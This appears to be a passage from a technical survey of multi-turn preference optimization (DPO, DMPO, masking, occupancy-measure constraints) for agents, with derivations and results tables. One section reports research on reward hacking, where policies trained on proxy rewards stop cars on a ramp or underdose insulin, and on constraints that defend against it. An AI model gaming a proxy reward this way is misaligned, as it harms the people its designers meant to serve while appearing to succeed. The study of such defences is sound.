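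The bold offer is worth 5.5 on average, so its Q is 5.5, compared with 6 for the standard offer. The optimal log-ratio is therefore 0.5 higher for the standard offer, and the optimal policy makes the bold offer with probability σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378. Luck is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 after an acceptance and −5.5 after a refusal.

### Counting outside text as the model's own

If the training code leaves the customer's reply in the loss, the single-reply derivation applies to the whole transcript, and its optimum gives each transcript the probability P_ref(τ) exp(R(τ))/Z. This raises the probability of both the good reply and the offer that led to it, so the model in effect chooses its offers as if it could also choose the customer's answers. If the reference model predicts the customer's replies at their true rates, the standard offer has weight e^6 ≈ 403 and the bold offer 0.55e^10 + 0.45 ≈ 12,115. The trained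 model then makes the bold offer 97% of the time and predicts acceptance with a probability above 0.9999, though real customers still refuse it 45% of the time.

When replies are random, Song and colleagues' derivation has this same optimum, even though their loss includes only the model's own turns.

Xiong and colleagues formatted the interpreter's output as user messages. They masked it by setting the label of every token in a user message to −100, which makes the training code skip those tokens. They compared DPO with this mask to DPO on the unmasked transcript. The models had up to six rounds to solve each problem. For each training problem, they sampled 30 attempts and paired a random attempt that reached the right answer with one that did not. They trained for three iterations, sampling new attempts each time. The scores are the percentages of test problems solved on GSM8K, which contains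 grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder problems.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K unmasked | GSM8K masked | MATH before | MATH unmasked | MATH masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 51.0 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

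Masking adds between 1.1 and 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. It also helps in all eight comparisons that use KTO, a related method that learns from single runs marked good or bad, but by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. Other choices mattered more than masking. With the reference policy kept fixed instead of updated after each iteration, masked training of Gemma 1.1 7B reached only 79.9 and 48.0, lower than the unmasked run in the table.

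Since the interpreter is deterministic, luck is zero with or without the mask, and the gains come entirely from removing outside tokens. Those tokens still affect the loss because the model cannot predict program output perfectly. Unmasked training can widen the gap between a right and a wrong run by making the right run's printed output more probable, without improving any code. Xiong and colleagues also point to badly written programs that return long, garbled messages, which the unmasked loss trains the model to predict.

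*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes masking as the main difference between its multi-turn loss and ordinary DPO, but masking does not correct for trajectories that turn out better or worse because of random replies.

### What masking leaves in

In the sales task, the masked loss gives the bold offer the same log-ratio whether the customer accepts or refuses. One number therefore has to fit two very different comparisons. An accepted bold offer beats the standard offer by 4, so under the Bradley–Terry model a judge prefers it σ(4) ≈ 98.2% of the time. A refused one trails by 6, and the judge prefers it σ(−6) ≈ 0.25% of the time. On average the bold offer wins

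0.55 × 0.982 + 0.45 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.541

of its comparisons with the standard offer. The loss is lowest when the model's score gap reproduces this rate, which takes a gap of log(0.541/0.459) ≈ 0.165 in favour of the bold offer. The correct gap is 0.5 in favour of the standard one.

| Policy | Probability of the bold offer | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.378 | 5.781 |
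| Reference, no training | 0.500 | 5.750 |
| Masked loss | 0.541 | 5.726 |
| Unmasked loss | 0.968 | 4.965 |

Masking avoids most of the damage, but the resulting policy is still slightly worse than the policy before training. More data would not help, because these figures are already for unlimited comparisons.

The bias arises because the logistic function flattens out. Luck averages to zero in the returns, since 0.55 × 4.5 equals 0.45 × 5.5, so regressing on the returns would give the bold offer its true mean of 5.5. The preference loss averages win rates instead. A lead of 4 already wins 98% of comparisons and a lead of 40 could win hardly any more, so the loss depends mostly on how often the bold offer comes out ahead and little on the size of its lead.

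When differences in return are small, the logistic function is almost straight and the bias nearly disappears. With every reward in the sales task divided by ten, the correct gap is 0.05 in favour of the standard offer and the masked loss gives 0.045. At the other extreme, labels have no noise and the higher return is always preferred. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that such labels can be insufficient to identify the best action. In its example, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either −10 or a positive prize, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking for a prize of 11 but not for a prize of 9. The labels are the same in both cases, because winning the prize is always preferred to playing safe and playing safe is always preferred to losing, so no loss function can distinguish the two cases from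 the labels alone.

Pass-or-fail tasks are less exposed. Consider one decision between two actions that succeed with probabilities p and q, and keep only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. The first action wins with odds of p(1 − q) to q(1 − p), so the masked loss fits a gap of

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)].

The action more likely to succeed always gets the higher score. The size of the gap is wrong, though. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 it comes to 0.81, whereas with a reward of 1 for success and β = 1 the optimal gap is 0.1. Training would thus move the model in the right direction, but much further than the KL penalty is meant to allow. (This calculation is not from a source, and it covers only a single decision.)

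### Labels that judge the decision

The masked loss would be right if the labels did not depend on luck. This is the premise of the regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed as an account of how people compare behaviour. In a deterministic environment, they define the regret of a step as V(s) − [r + V(s′)], the value lost by taking it. With random replies, this definition would penalize a sound decision that turned out badly. They therefore add the luck of that step, [r + V(s′)] − Q(s, a), to get V(s) − Q(s, a), under which buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even when the ticket wins.

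Contrastive preference learning (Hejna and colleagues) uses this model. Negated regret is the advantage, which equals βℓ for the optimal policy. This equality holds at every turn and already averages over replies, so the derivation needs no telescoping sum and has no luck term. Hejna and colleagues mainly use an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy, which makes the advantage proportional to the log-probability itself. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents the version with a KL penalty. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels that follow this model, their loss recovers the optimal policy in any Markov decision process, random or not.

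In the sales task, a judge who follows the regret model prefers the bold offer in σ(−0.5) ≈ 37.8% of comparisons, whatever the customer answers. The masked loss fits that rate and arrives at the optimal policy. The same formula produced 0.541 earlier, with different labels.

It is uncertain whether people label this way. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better than summed reward did, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (random guessing gives 0.69). The experiment shows that people consider how promising the situation is at the start and end of a clip. But the van always went where its driver steered it, so the experiment offers no evidence on how people treat luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes,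 depending on their training and the labelling interface.

Complete runs from the same prompt can't distinguish the two models in deterministic tasks either, because the models make the same predictions there, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes.

The results for contrastive preference learning don't resolve it either. Hejna and colleagues ran their main tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks and computed the labels from the estimated regret of an expert policy, so the labels fitted the assumption by construction. With one comparison for every two segments, and the robot's state as input, their method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. They also tried sets of 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. Their method beat a baseline that first learns a reward function on one hopping dataset (109.1 to 88.6)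 but lost to it on one walking dataset (48.3 to 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not follow the regret model because a single person produced them using rules fixed in advance.

There is also a practical objection. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that a labeller may not know the optimal policy and so cannot estimate regret against it. Someone reading a sales transcript can see that the customer refused, but not how often other customers accept, which they would need to know to judge the offer fairly. Labellers therefore seem more likely to judge by outcome unless they are instructed otherwise.

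Most automatic labels for agents are based on outcomes by design. Xiong and colleagues check the final answer, and Truong and colleagues also define the preference by the final outcome. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents to work at a command line, labels the higher-scoring of two runs in the same environment as preferred. These labels do no harm when the tools are deterministic, but when a simulated customer's replies vary, the labels in the training data partly reflect which replies the agent happened to get.

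A developer who can replay the environment can avoid this problem. Xiong and colleagues describe scoring an intermediate step by the share of N continuations that end in the right answer, and note that this estimates Q without the KL penalty. Similarly, replaying the bold offer against many simulated customers would give an average score near 5.5, which a judge could compare with 6 instead of comparing single outcomes. This requires N continuations for every step, and a developer can't replay a conversation with a real person.

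### Keeping outcome labels and correcting for luck

The other option is to keep labels that reflect outcomes and have the training method account for luck. Xiong and colleagues sketch one way to do this. A second network learns the value V, sampled replies give an estimate of its average, and the estimated luck is added to the loss as a margin that differs from pair to pair. In the sales task, the correct gap of −0.5 plus luck of 4.5 gives 4 for an accepted bold offer, and −0.5 plus luck of −5.5 gives −6 for a refused one. These are the true differences in return, so the optimal policy now fits both comparisons. But much of DPO's appeal is that it needs no value network. Xiong and colleagues concede that this version begins to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning, and they left it for future work.

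Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, had already found a different route. They keep the assumption that labels follow summed reward, but rearrange the Bellman equation to express the reward through Q:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

They substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model and train a Q-function on the preferences, with no separate reward model. They also penalize large implied rewards. Without the penalty, all the rewards could rise by the same amount, which would change Q but not the preferences between segments of equal length. Because the formula averages over next states, the 10 and the 0 in the sales task combine into the correct Q of 5.5 for the bold offer. If the single observed next state replaced the average, Q(s, a) − γV(s′) would equal the reward minus the discounted luck, and the problem would return with the opposite sign.

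*SP3O* addresses random environments directly. Assmus and colleagues argue that DPO extends only to deterministic transitions, while real tasks have randomness "from both environments and the interaction with humans". Their method collects several labels for each pair and applies the inverse of the logistic function to the share of votes, which turns it back into an estimated difference in return. It averages these differences only afterwards, weighting each by how probable the new policies make the two segments relative to the policy that generated them. The order of the two steps is what matters for luck. In the sales task, the estimates would be 4 for accepted offers and −6 for refused ones, and

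0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 6 = −0.5,

which is the correct gap.

This takes many labels per pair. Even with 50, a judge following the Bradley–Terry model has about an 88% chance of rejecting a refused bold offer every time. The inverse logistic of a unanimous vote is infinite, so the estimates then need a cap, which brings back part of the bias.

Assmus and colleagues did use 50 simulated labels per pair in their robot experiments, where they compared segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. In the longest version of each of three tasks, their method beat online DPO and two other methods with at least one of these segment lengths. They also trained GPT-J 6B, an older open language model, to write less toxic continuations. Their method produced text that was less toxic than online DPO's at the same distance from the original model, and about as toxic as that of P3O, the method it generalizes. These experiments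 varied the length of the tasks but not their randomness, and the language model received no replies.

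## Replacing the policy constraint with an occupancy-measure constraint

DMPO keeps the outcome labels and changes the penalty. Instead of comparing action probabilities, Shi and colleagues compare how often the trained model and the reference policy reach each state and take each action there. They expect this constraint to limit the build-up of errors, as similar constraints do in imitation learning. Their derivation produces a single normalizing constant for all states, but it leaves out the conditions a distribution must meet for any policy to produce it.

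### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^(t−1) P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Suppose someone interrupts a trajectory after each turn with probability 1 − γ. Then d_π(s, a) is the probability that (s, a) is the last pair before the interruption. The sum runs over infinitely many turns, so a finished trajectory needs a state to remain in. *Iterative Policy Optimization* adds an end state that a trajectory never leaves, which also works here if that state gives zero reward and has a single dummy action. Shi and colleagues stop the sum after T turns and rescale it, which gives a proper distribution only if every trajectory has length T.

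Occupancy measures are convenient because expected reward is linear in them: Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) equals the expected discounted return times 1 − γ. However, most distributions over state-action pairs are not the occupancy measure of any policy. A policy can act in a state only as often as it gets there, so d must satisfy

Σ_a′ d(s′, a′) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) d(s, a)

for every state s′, where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side is what flows in from the start and from earlier pairs. These are the flow constraints. Any d that satisfies them comes from the policy π(a|s) = d(s, a)/Σ_b d(s, b). *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) proves a more general result for tasks with successive layers of states: linear constraints pick out exactly the achievable occupancy measures even if the learner knows the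 transition probabilities only to within a set.

### DMPO's claimed optimum

DMPO's objective is to

maximize Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) − β KL(d_π ‖ d_ref),

where d_ref is the reference policy's occupancy measure. This looks like the single-reply problem with the pair (s, a) in place of the reply y, and Shi and colleagues give the corresponding solution:

d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) exp(r(s, a)/β)/Z.

Here Z sums over states as well as actions, so it is one number for the whole task. Rearranging gives

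r(s, a) = β log[d*(s, a)/d_ref(s, a)] + β log Z.

Because this Z still enters once per turn, the next step is to normalize by trajectory length. *SDPO* uses the same objective and formula for dialogue, with the conversation so far as the state.

The single-reply solution holds because the reply probabilities only have to sum to one. An occupancy measure must also satisfy the flow constraints, and d* generally doesn't. To show this with the two-turn task, we set γ = 1, leave out the end state, and count expected visits without normalizing them.

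| State and action | Visits under the reference policy | exp(r/β) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one, A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turn one, B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turn two, A | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.680 |
| Turn two, B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The second-turn state has a mass of 0.680 + 0.25 = 0.930, but A, the only action that leads there, has a mass of 0.5. Dividing every mass by Z doesn't change their ratio. No policy can reach turn two more often than it chooses A at turn one, so no policy can produce these masses.

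Late in their paper, Shi and colleagues concede that "achieving the optimal solution may not always be feasible" for an arbitrary reward, and they correctly attribute the difficulty to each state containing the previous one. They still call DMPO a good approximation and say that it optimizes the objective precisely in many cases, but they don't identify those cases.

We can see what d* implies by reading a policy off it. Write d_ref(s) for the reference policy's total time in s, so that d_ref(s, a) = d_ref(s) π_ref(a|s). Dividing d*(s, a) by its sum over actions cancels d_ref(s)/Z and leaves

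π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β)/Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β).

This is the one-turn formula from the original complaint, which ignores everything after the current turn. In the small task it again gives A probability one half at turn one. The state-dependent normalizers also remain, now as part of the total that d* assigns to each state, d_ref(s) Z(s)/Z.

### When the formula would be feasible

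The exact condition is easy to derive, though it does not appear in the DMPO paper. Suppose that taking a in s always leads to s′, and that nothing else does. The flow constraint at s′ requires

d_ref(s′) Z(s′)/Z = γ d_ref(s, a) exp(r(s, a)/β)/Z.

The reference policy's own occupancy measure satisfies d_ref(s′) = γ d_ref(s, a). Cancelling these factors and Z, then taking logarithms, leaves

r(s, a) = β log Z(s′).

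The immediate reward for every action must therefore equal the value of the next state under the one-turn formula. If the reply is random, Z(s′) must also be the same after every possible reply. At the first state, the corresponding condition is Z(s_1) = Z.

Tasks that give a reward only at the end usually break this condition. Their earlier actions get zero reward, so every state after the first would need Z(s′) = 1. But with rewards between 0 and 1, Z(s′) exceeds 1 if the reference policy has any chance of getting a positive reward in s′. The formula is therefore infeasible whenever the reference policy sometimes succeeds after the first turn. Shi and colleagues test DMPO on three tasks, all with a final reward between 0 and 1.

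One exception arises in the small task when 0.620 is subtracted from both second-turn rewards, which makes Z(s′) = 1. Turn two then has zero value, so a policy that ignores it still chooses correctly at turn one. This exception depends on leaving out the end state. If each finished run continues in its own end state, where it earns nothing, the condition requires the last action to earn zero and, working backward, every earlier action to earn zero too.

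### One multiplier per state

The correct optimization includes the flow constraints. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) solves it for deterministic environments with an infinite horizon. The paper optimizes over the occupancy measure d directly, because d depends nonlinearly on the policy. The objective is concave in d and the constraints are linear, so any stationary point is optimal.

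The method attaches a Lagrange multiplier α(s) to the flow constraint at each state. This adds to the objective the term

Σ_s α(s) [(1 − γ) ρ(s) + inflow to s − Σ_a d(s, a)].

A given d(s, a) appears twice in the new term. It counts as time spent in s, with coefficient −α(s), and as inflow to the next state s′, with coefficient γα(s′). Setting the derivative with respect to d(s, a) to zero gives

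r(s, a) − β log[d*(s, a)/d_ref(s, a)] − β + γα(s′) − α(s) = 0,

and therefore

r(s, a) = β log[d*(s, a)/d_ref(s, a)] + β + α(s) − γα(s′).

(In the paper's appendix, the signs of the multipliers change from line to line. This version keeps them consistent.)

DMPO's formula has the constant β log Z where this one has the constant β, and it lacks the last two terms. Those terms depend on the state, and they have the same form as V(s) − γV(s′) in the soft Q-function derivation. They also telescope in the same way when one adds up the discounted rewards, which leaves

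Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t = β Σ_t γ^(t−1) log[d*(s_t, a_t)/d_ref(s_t, a_t)] + β/(1 − γ) + α(s_1).

The last two terms are the same for both trajectories in a pair, so they cancel in the Bradley–Terry model. Nika and colleagues therefore get a preference loss that has no normalizer and doesn't divide by length. As before, if the replies were random, a luck term would remain in the sum.

They note that the d that minimizes their loss on a finite dataset may violate the flow constraints, so they restrict the search to distributions that satisfy them. In their setting, log d is linear in a list of features, up to a normalizing constant, and only some coefficient values give an achievable occupancy measure. The loss also requires the reference policy's occupancy measure, which is hard to compute, so they suggest treating its contribution as a quantity to tune. The paper is theoretical. They use the loss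 to compare how much data DPO and the older reward-model approach require, and argue that the older approach does better when the reward is simpler than the policy.

Neither difficulty arises for a language model trained on transcripts. The model outputs action probabilities, so it defines a policy for any parameter values, and its occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. When the state is a history, the ratio of two occupancy measures is also easy to compute, as the next derivation shows.

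The flow constraints also pose no problem when a derivation optimizes over whole trajectories, as *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) does for software agents. It requires only that the trajectory probabilities sum to one, assigns zero probability to trajectories that the environment cannot produce, and finds that the optimum keeps its usual form. This is correct in a deterministic environment, because some policy can produce any given distribution over the possible complete trajectories from a prompt. At each history, that policy's probability of taking an action is the fraction of the remaining trajectory probability that follows that action. Reweighting trajectories by exp(R(τ)/β) therefore gives a distribution that a policy can produce, whereas reweighting state-action pairs separately usually does not.

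### With histories as states, the penalties coincide

When the state is the full history, the pair (s_t, a_t) records every earlier action and reply. It can occur only at turn t and only in one way, so its share of time is a single product:

d_π(s_t, a_t) = (1 − γ) γ^(t−1) ρ(s_1) π(a_1|s_1) P(s_2|s_1, a_1) π(a_2|s_2) … π(a_t|s_t).

Everything except the policy's own choices is the same for the trained model and the reference policy. Hence

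log[d_π(s_t, a_t)/d_ref(s_t, a_t)] = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_t.

Shi and colleagues use this cancellation to make their loss computable, although their printed product stops at a_{t−1} and so omits the current action.

Averaging the log-ratio over d_π gives the divergence between the occupancy measures:

KL(d_π ‖ d_ref) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^(t−1) E[ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t].

The log-ratio ℓ_k appears in the terms for turn k and every later turn. Its total weight is (1 − γ)(γ^(k−1) + γ^k + …) = γ^(k−1). For a given history s_k, the average of ℓ_k over the model's actions is the policy KL at s_k, written KL_k. Therefore

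KL(d_π ‖ d_ref) = E[Σ_k γ^(k−1) KL_k].

The occupancy penalty equals the ordinary policy penalty with discounting. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves this equality for deterministic environments in which exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state, and applies it to text that a model writes token by token. The proof above also covers random replies from users and tools, because the history includes each reply.

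To check this on the small task, let γ = 0.5 and let the trained model choose A with probability 0.65 at turn one and 0.731 at turn two.

| Situation | Reference share | Trained share | Log of the ratio | Share × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one, A | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.262 | 0.085 |
| Turn one, B | 0.250 | 0.175 | −0.357 | −0.062 |
| Turn two, A | 0.0625 | 0.119 | 0.642 | 0.076 |
| Turn two, B | 0.0625 | 0.044 | −0.358 | −0.016 |
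| Ended after B | 0.250 | 0.175 | −0.357 | −0.062 |
| Ended after A, A | 0.0625 | 0.119 | 0.642 | 0.076 |
| Ended after A, B | 0.0625 | 0.044 | −0.358 | −0.016 |

The unrounded entries in the last column add up to 0.082. On the other side of the equation, the policy KL is 0.046 at turn one and 0.111 at turn two. The model reaches turn two with probability 0.65, so the discounted sum is 0.046 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.111 = 0.082.

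The equality holds only if each end state includes the transcript of its run. If all finished runs share one end state, the last three rows merge into one with shares of 0.375 and 0.3375, and the divergence falls to 0.048. *Iterative Policy Optimization* uses a single shared end state, which causes no problem in that paper but would break the equality here.

### What DMPO's objective really asks for

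Substituting the equality into DMPO's objective turns it into

(1 − γ) E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) r_t] − β E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) KL_t].

Apart from an overall factor of 1 − γ, this is the discounted objective from the soft Q-function derivation, with β/(1 − γ) as the penalty coefficient. At γ = 0.9, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 1. Since developers tune β anyway, the rescaling matters little. In a deterministic environment, the matching loss therefore has weights γ^(t−1) and no length adjustment. Replacing the log of the occupancy ratio with ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t turns the loss of Nika and colleagues into the same loss, because ℓ_k then gets a total weight of γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). DMPO stops this sum at the last turn of each trajectory, so the resulting weights depend on trajectory length.

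The small task shows how far the claimed optimum is from the real one. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the effective penalty coefficient is 2. At turn two, the best probability of A is σ(1/2) ≈ 0.622, and the state is worth 2 log((1 + e^0.5)/2) ≈ 0.562. At turn one, choosing A is worth half of that, 0.281, so the best probability of A is σ(0.281/2) ≈ 0.535.

| Policy | P(A) at turn one | P(A) at turn two | DMPO's objective |
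|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.535 | 0.622 | 0.0727 |
| Policy read off d* | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.0636 |
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0625 |

If d* were achievable, it would score β log Z ≈ 0.102, well above what any policy can reach. The policy derived from d* is barely better than no training. It moves too far at turn two because the formula has no penalty for the end states those choices lead to, and it doesn't move at turn one because the formula gives A no credit for what follows.

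Shi and colleagues defend their approximation by writing that in multi-turn dynamic environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective". This is wrong for deterministic environments, where the γ-weighted loss has the right optimum. If replies are random, the occupancy constraint does not help either, because with history states it is the same penalty as before, so the luck term remains.

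### Compounding errors

The other argument for the occupancy constraint comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert. The standard fine-tuning loss compares the model with the expert only in states that the expert visited. One mistake can take the model to a state where it has not been trained, and it may then make another mistake and drift further away. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chooses actions at random once it has left the expert's path. Matching the expert's occupancy measure would instead favour actions that return the model to the path, because time spent in states the expert never visits increases the mismatch.

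That argument requires different histories to lead to the same state. Suppose an agent in a text world has to fetch something from the kitchen but first walks into the bedroom by mistake. If the state is just the room the agent is in, it can still reach the expert's state by walking to the kitchen. But Shi and colleagues define the state as the transcript, which will contain the detour whatever the agent does next, so their setup rules out the recovery their argument relies on.

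For example, suppose two links on a website lead to the same page, and the reference policy clicks the second one 1% of the time. A new policy always clicks the second link and then behaves like the reference policy. Its policy KL is log 100 ≈ 4.6 at turn one and zero afterward. If the state is the current page, the two policies have identical occupancy from turn two onward, so the occupancy KL is only (1 − γ) × 4.6, or 0.46 at γ = 0.9. If the state is the transcript, every later state includes the unusual click, so the occupancy KL is 4.6.

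This example reflects the general rule that merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. Treating several histories as one state therefore cannot raise the occupancy KL, which is at most the discounted sum of policy KLs for any definition of the state. So at a given β, with the reward term unchanged, an occupancy constraint is never stricter than a policy constraint. It penalizes deviations less when they leave the agent in familiar states.

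The comparison with imitation learning has two further problems. First, fine-tuning is fragile because it averages its loss only over the expert's states. The policy KL in the DPO objective does not share this weakness, because it averages over the states that the trained model visits, including those off the expert's path. Second, DMPO measures distance from the reference policy, which is the fine-tuned model and not the expert. Staying close to that model's occupancy measure preserves whatever errors it has already accumulated.

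Shi and colleagues take DMPO's gains over the fine-tuned model as a sign that it reduces compounding errors. But ETO, which uses trajectory-level DPO with the ordinary policy constraint, also beat the fine-tuned model in the same comparison.

### Reward hacking: a setting in which the constraints differ

The choice of constraint can matter a good deal in tasks where many histories lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues study these constraints as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on its training reward but does badly at what its designers wanted. They call the training reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the state-action pairs that some base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

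One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone learns to stop a car on the motorway ramp, so traffic on the main road flows freely while the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

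Their main theorem bounds how badly this can go. Let J be the expected true reward and J̃ the expected proxy reward, σ and σ̃ their standard deviations under the base policy, and c their correlation there. For any policy π that visits only pairs the base policy also visits,

[J(π) − J(base)]/σ ≥ (1/c) { [J̃(π) − J̃(base)]/σ̃ − √((1 − c²) χ²) }.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average of d_π/d_base − 1 over pairs drawn from π. If the gain in proxy reward is larger than the square-root term, the true reward must have improved too. The divergence has more weight when the correlation is weaker.

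They also prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot give such a guarantee. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one it can't leave, and the proxy reverses the values of these two states. A policy that doubles this chance has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy at every step, but it spends much more time in the bad state. The penalty in this theorem is an average over the discounted horizon, and it shrinks toward zero as γ approaches one. The discounted sum of policy KLs, which appears in the equality for histories, doesn't shrink this way, because it is always at least as large as the occupancy KL.

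Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in the traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, a diabetes insulin treatment simulator, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. They tried several penalty strengths for each constraint, with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength, and higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

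| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Policy KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Policy χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

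The occupancy constraint outperformed the policy constraint in all four environments with either divergence. The difference is slight in traffic and large in insulin treatment, where the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure directly reflects this change in glucose. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalized policy performed far worse than one trained on the true reward, so the proxy remained a poor training objective even when hacking was prevented.

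Constraining only the time spent in each state, regardless of action, gave mixed results. With KL, it scored −10.24 in the pandemic simulator, better than the other constraints. In traffic, it did slightly worse than the policy constraint when both used KL and much worse when both used χ² (−2.18 against −1.29).

The results are consistent with the occupancy constraint being better at distinguishing harmful deviations from harmless ones. A policy KL penalizes an unusual action whether or not it leads to unusual states, so a penalty strong enough to prevent a slow drift may also prevent harmless improvements. The results do not show that the occupancy constraint is stricter, because the researchers tuned each penalty separately.

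The fifth experiment trained a chatbot to write single replies. The policy and occupancy-measure constraints are equivalent in that setting, so the experiment compared only the χ² and KL divergences. The median true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two constraints to differ once developers train language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, but this also requires changing either the divergence or the state. By the equality above, if the state is the whole transcript and the divergence is KL, the constraints are the same apart from discounting, however long the conversation and however random the replies. Using χ² would make them differ even with transcripts, because it averages the product of the turns' probability ratios, which does not split into a sum of separate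 penalties as the logarithm of that product does. The other way is to define the state by the situation in the environment, such as the current web page or the contents of a code repository.

DMPO's loss could not use such a definition without changes. It computes the occupancy ratio from the model's probabilities, which is possible because only one path leads to each transcript. When many paths lead to a web page, its occupancy is a sum over all of them, and the environment's unknown probabilities no longer cancel. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs, using new runs from both policies at every iteration. A developer who adopted this method would have to give up training on a fixed set of recorded comparisons, which is much of the reason for using DPO.

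## Normalizing by trajectory length

In DMPO, β log Z appears once per turn, so Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's return by its discounted number of turns. In a deterministic environment, the summed loss contains no normalizer, so this division isn't mathematically necessary. Dividing still changes how much each turn counts in training, and many developers now average over length in ordinary DPO too, for reasons largely unrelated to Z.

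### DMPO's final loss

In this section turns are numbered from zero, so a trajectory of T turns ends with turn T − 1. Its discounted number of turns is

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

DMPO's version of the Bradley–Terry model divides each discounted return by this number before comparing them. The score of a trajectory is

[(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T)] Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

which is a weighted average of its rewards, with weights that sum to one. Replacing each reward with β log[d*/d_ref] + β log Z therefore puts exactly one β log Z into each score, whatever the length, and the two cancel.

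What remains is a weighted average of the occupancy log-ratios. With histories as states, the log-ratio of the occupancies at turn t is ℓ_0 + … + ℓ_t. The policy log-ratio ℓ_t thus appears in the terms for turn t and for every later turn, and its total weight is

φ(t, T) = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T)] (γ^t + … + γ^(T−1)) = (γ^t − γ^T)/(1 − γ^T).

The DMPO loss is

L = −E log σ( β Σ_t φ(t, T_w) ℓ_t(τ_w) − β Σ_t φ(t, T_l) ℓ_t(τ_l) ).

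To produce these weights, the occupancy formula must include the current action, which Shi and colleagues omit. As printed, their formula would give the last turn of every trajectory a weight of zero, so a one-turn trajectory would contribute nothing. Ma and colleagues quote the weights as (1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T), without the factor γ^t that the sum produces. Without it, a small γ would make the weights nearly equal, whereas Shi and colleagues explain that a small γ reduces the influence of later turns.

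The table below gives the weights for a three-turn and a six-turn trajectory with γ = 0.9. The last column gives the weights from the discounted soft Q-function derivation, which do not depend on length.

| Turn | φ, three turns | φ, six turns | γ^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 3 | none | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 4 | none | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 5 | none | 0.13 | 0.59 |
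| Total | 1.93 | 3.19 | 2.71 for three turns, 4.69 for six |

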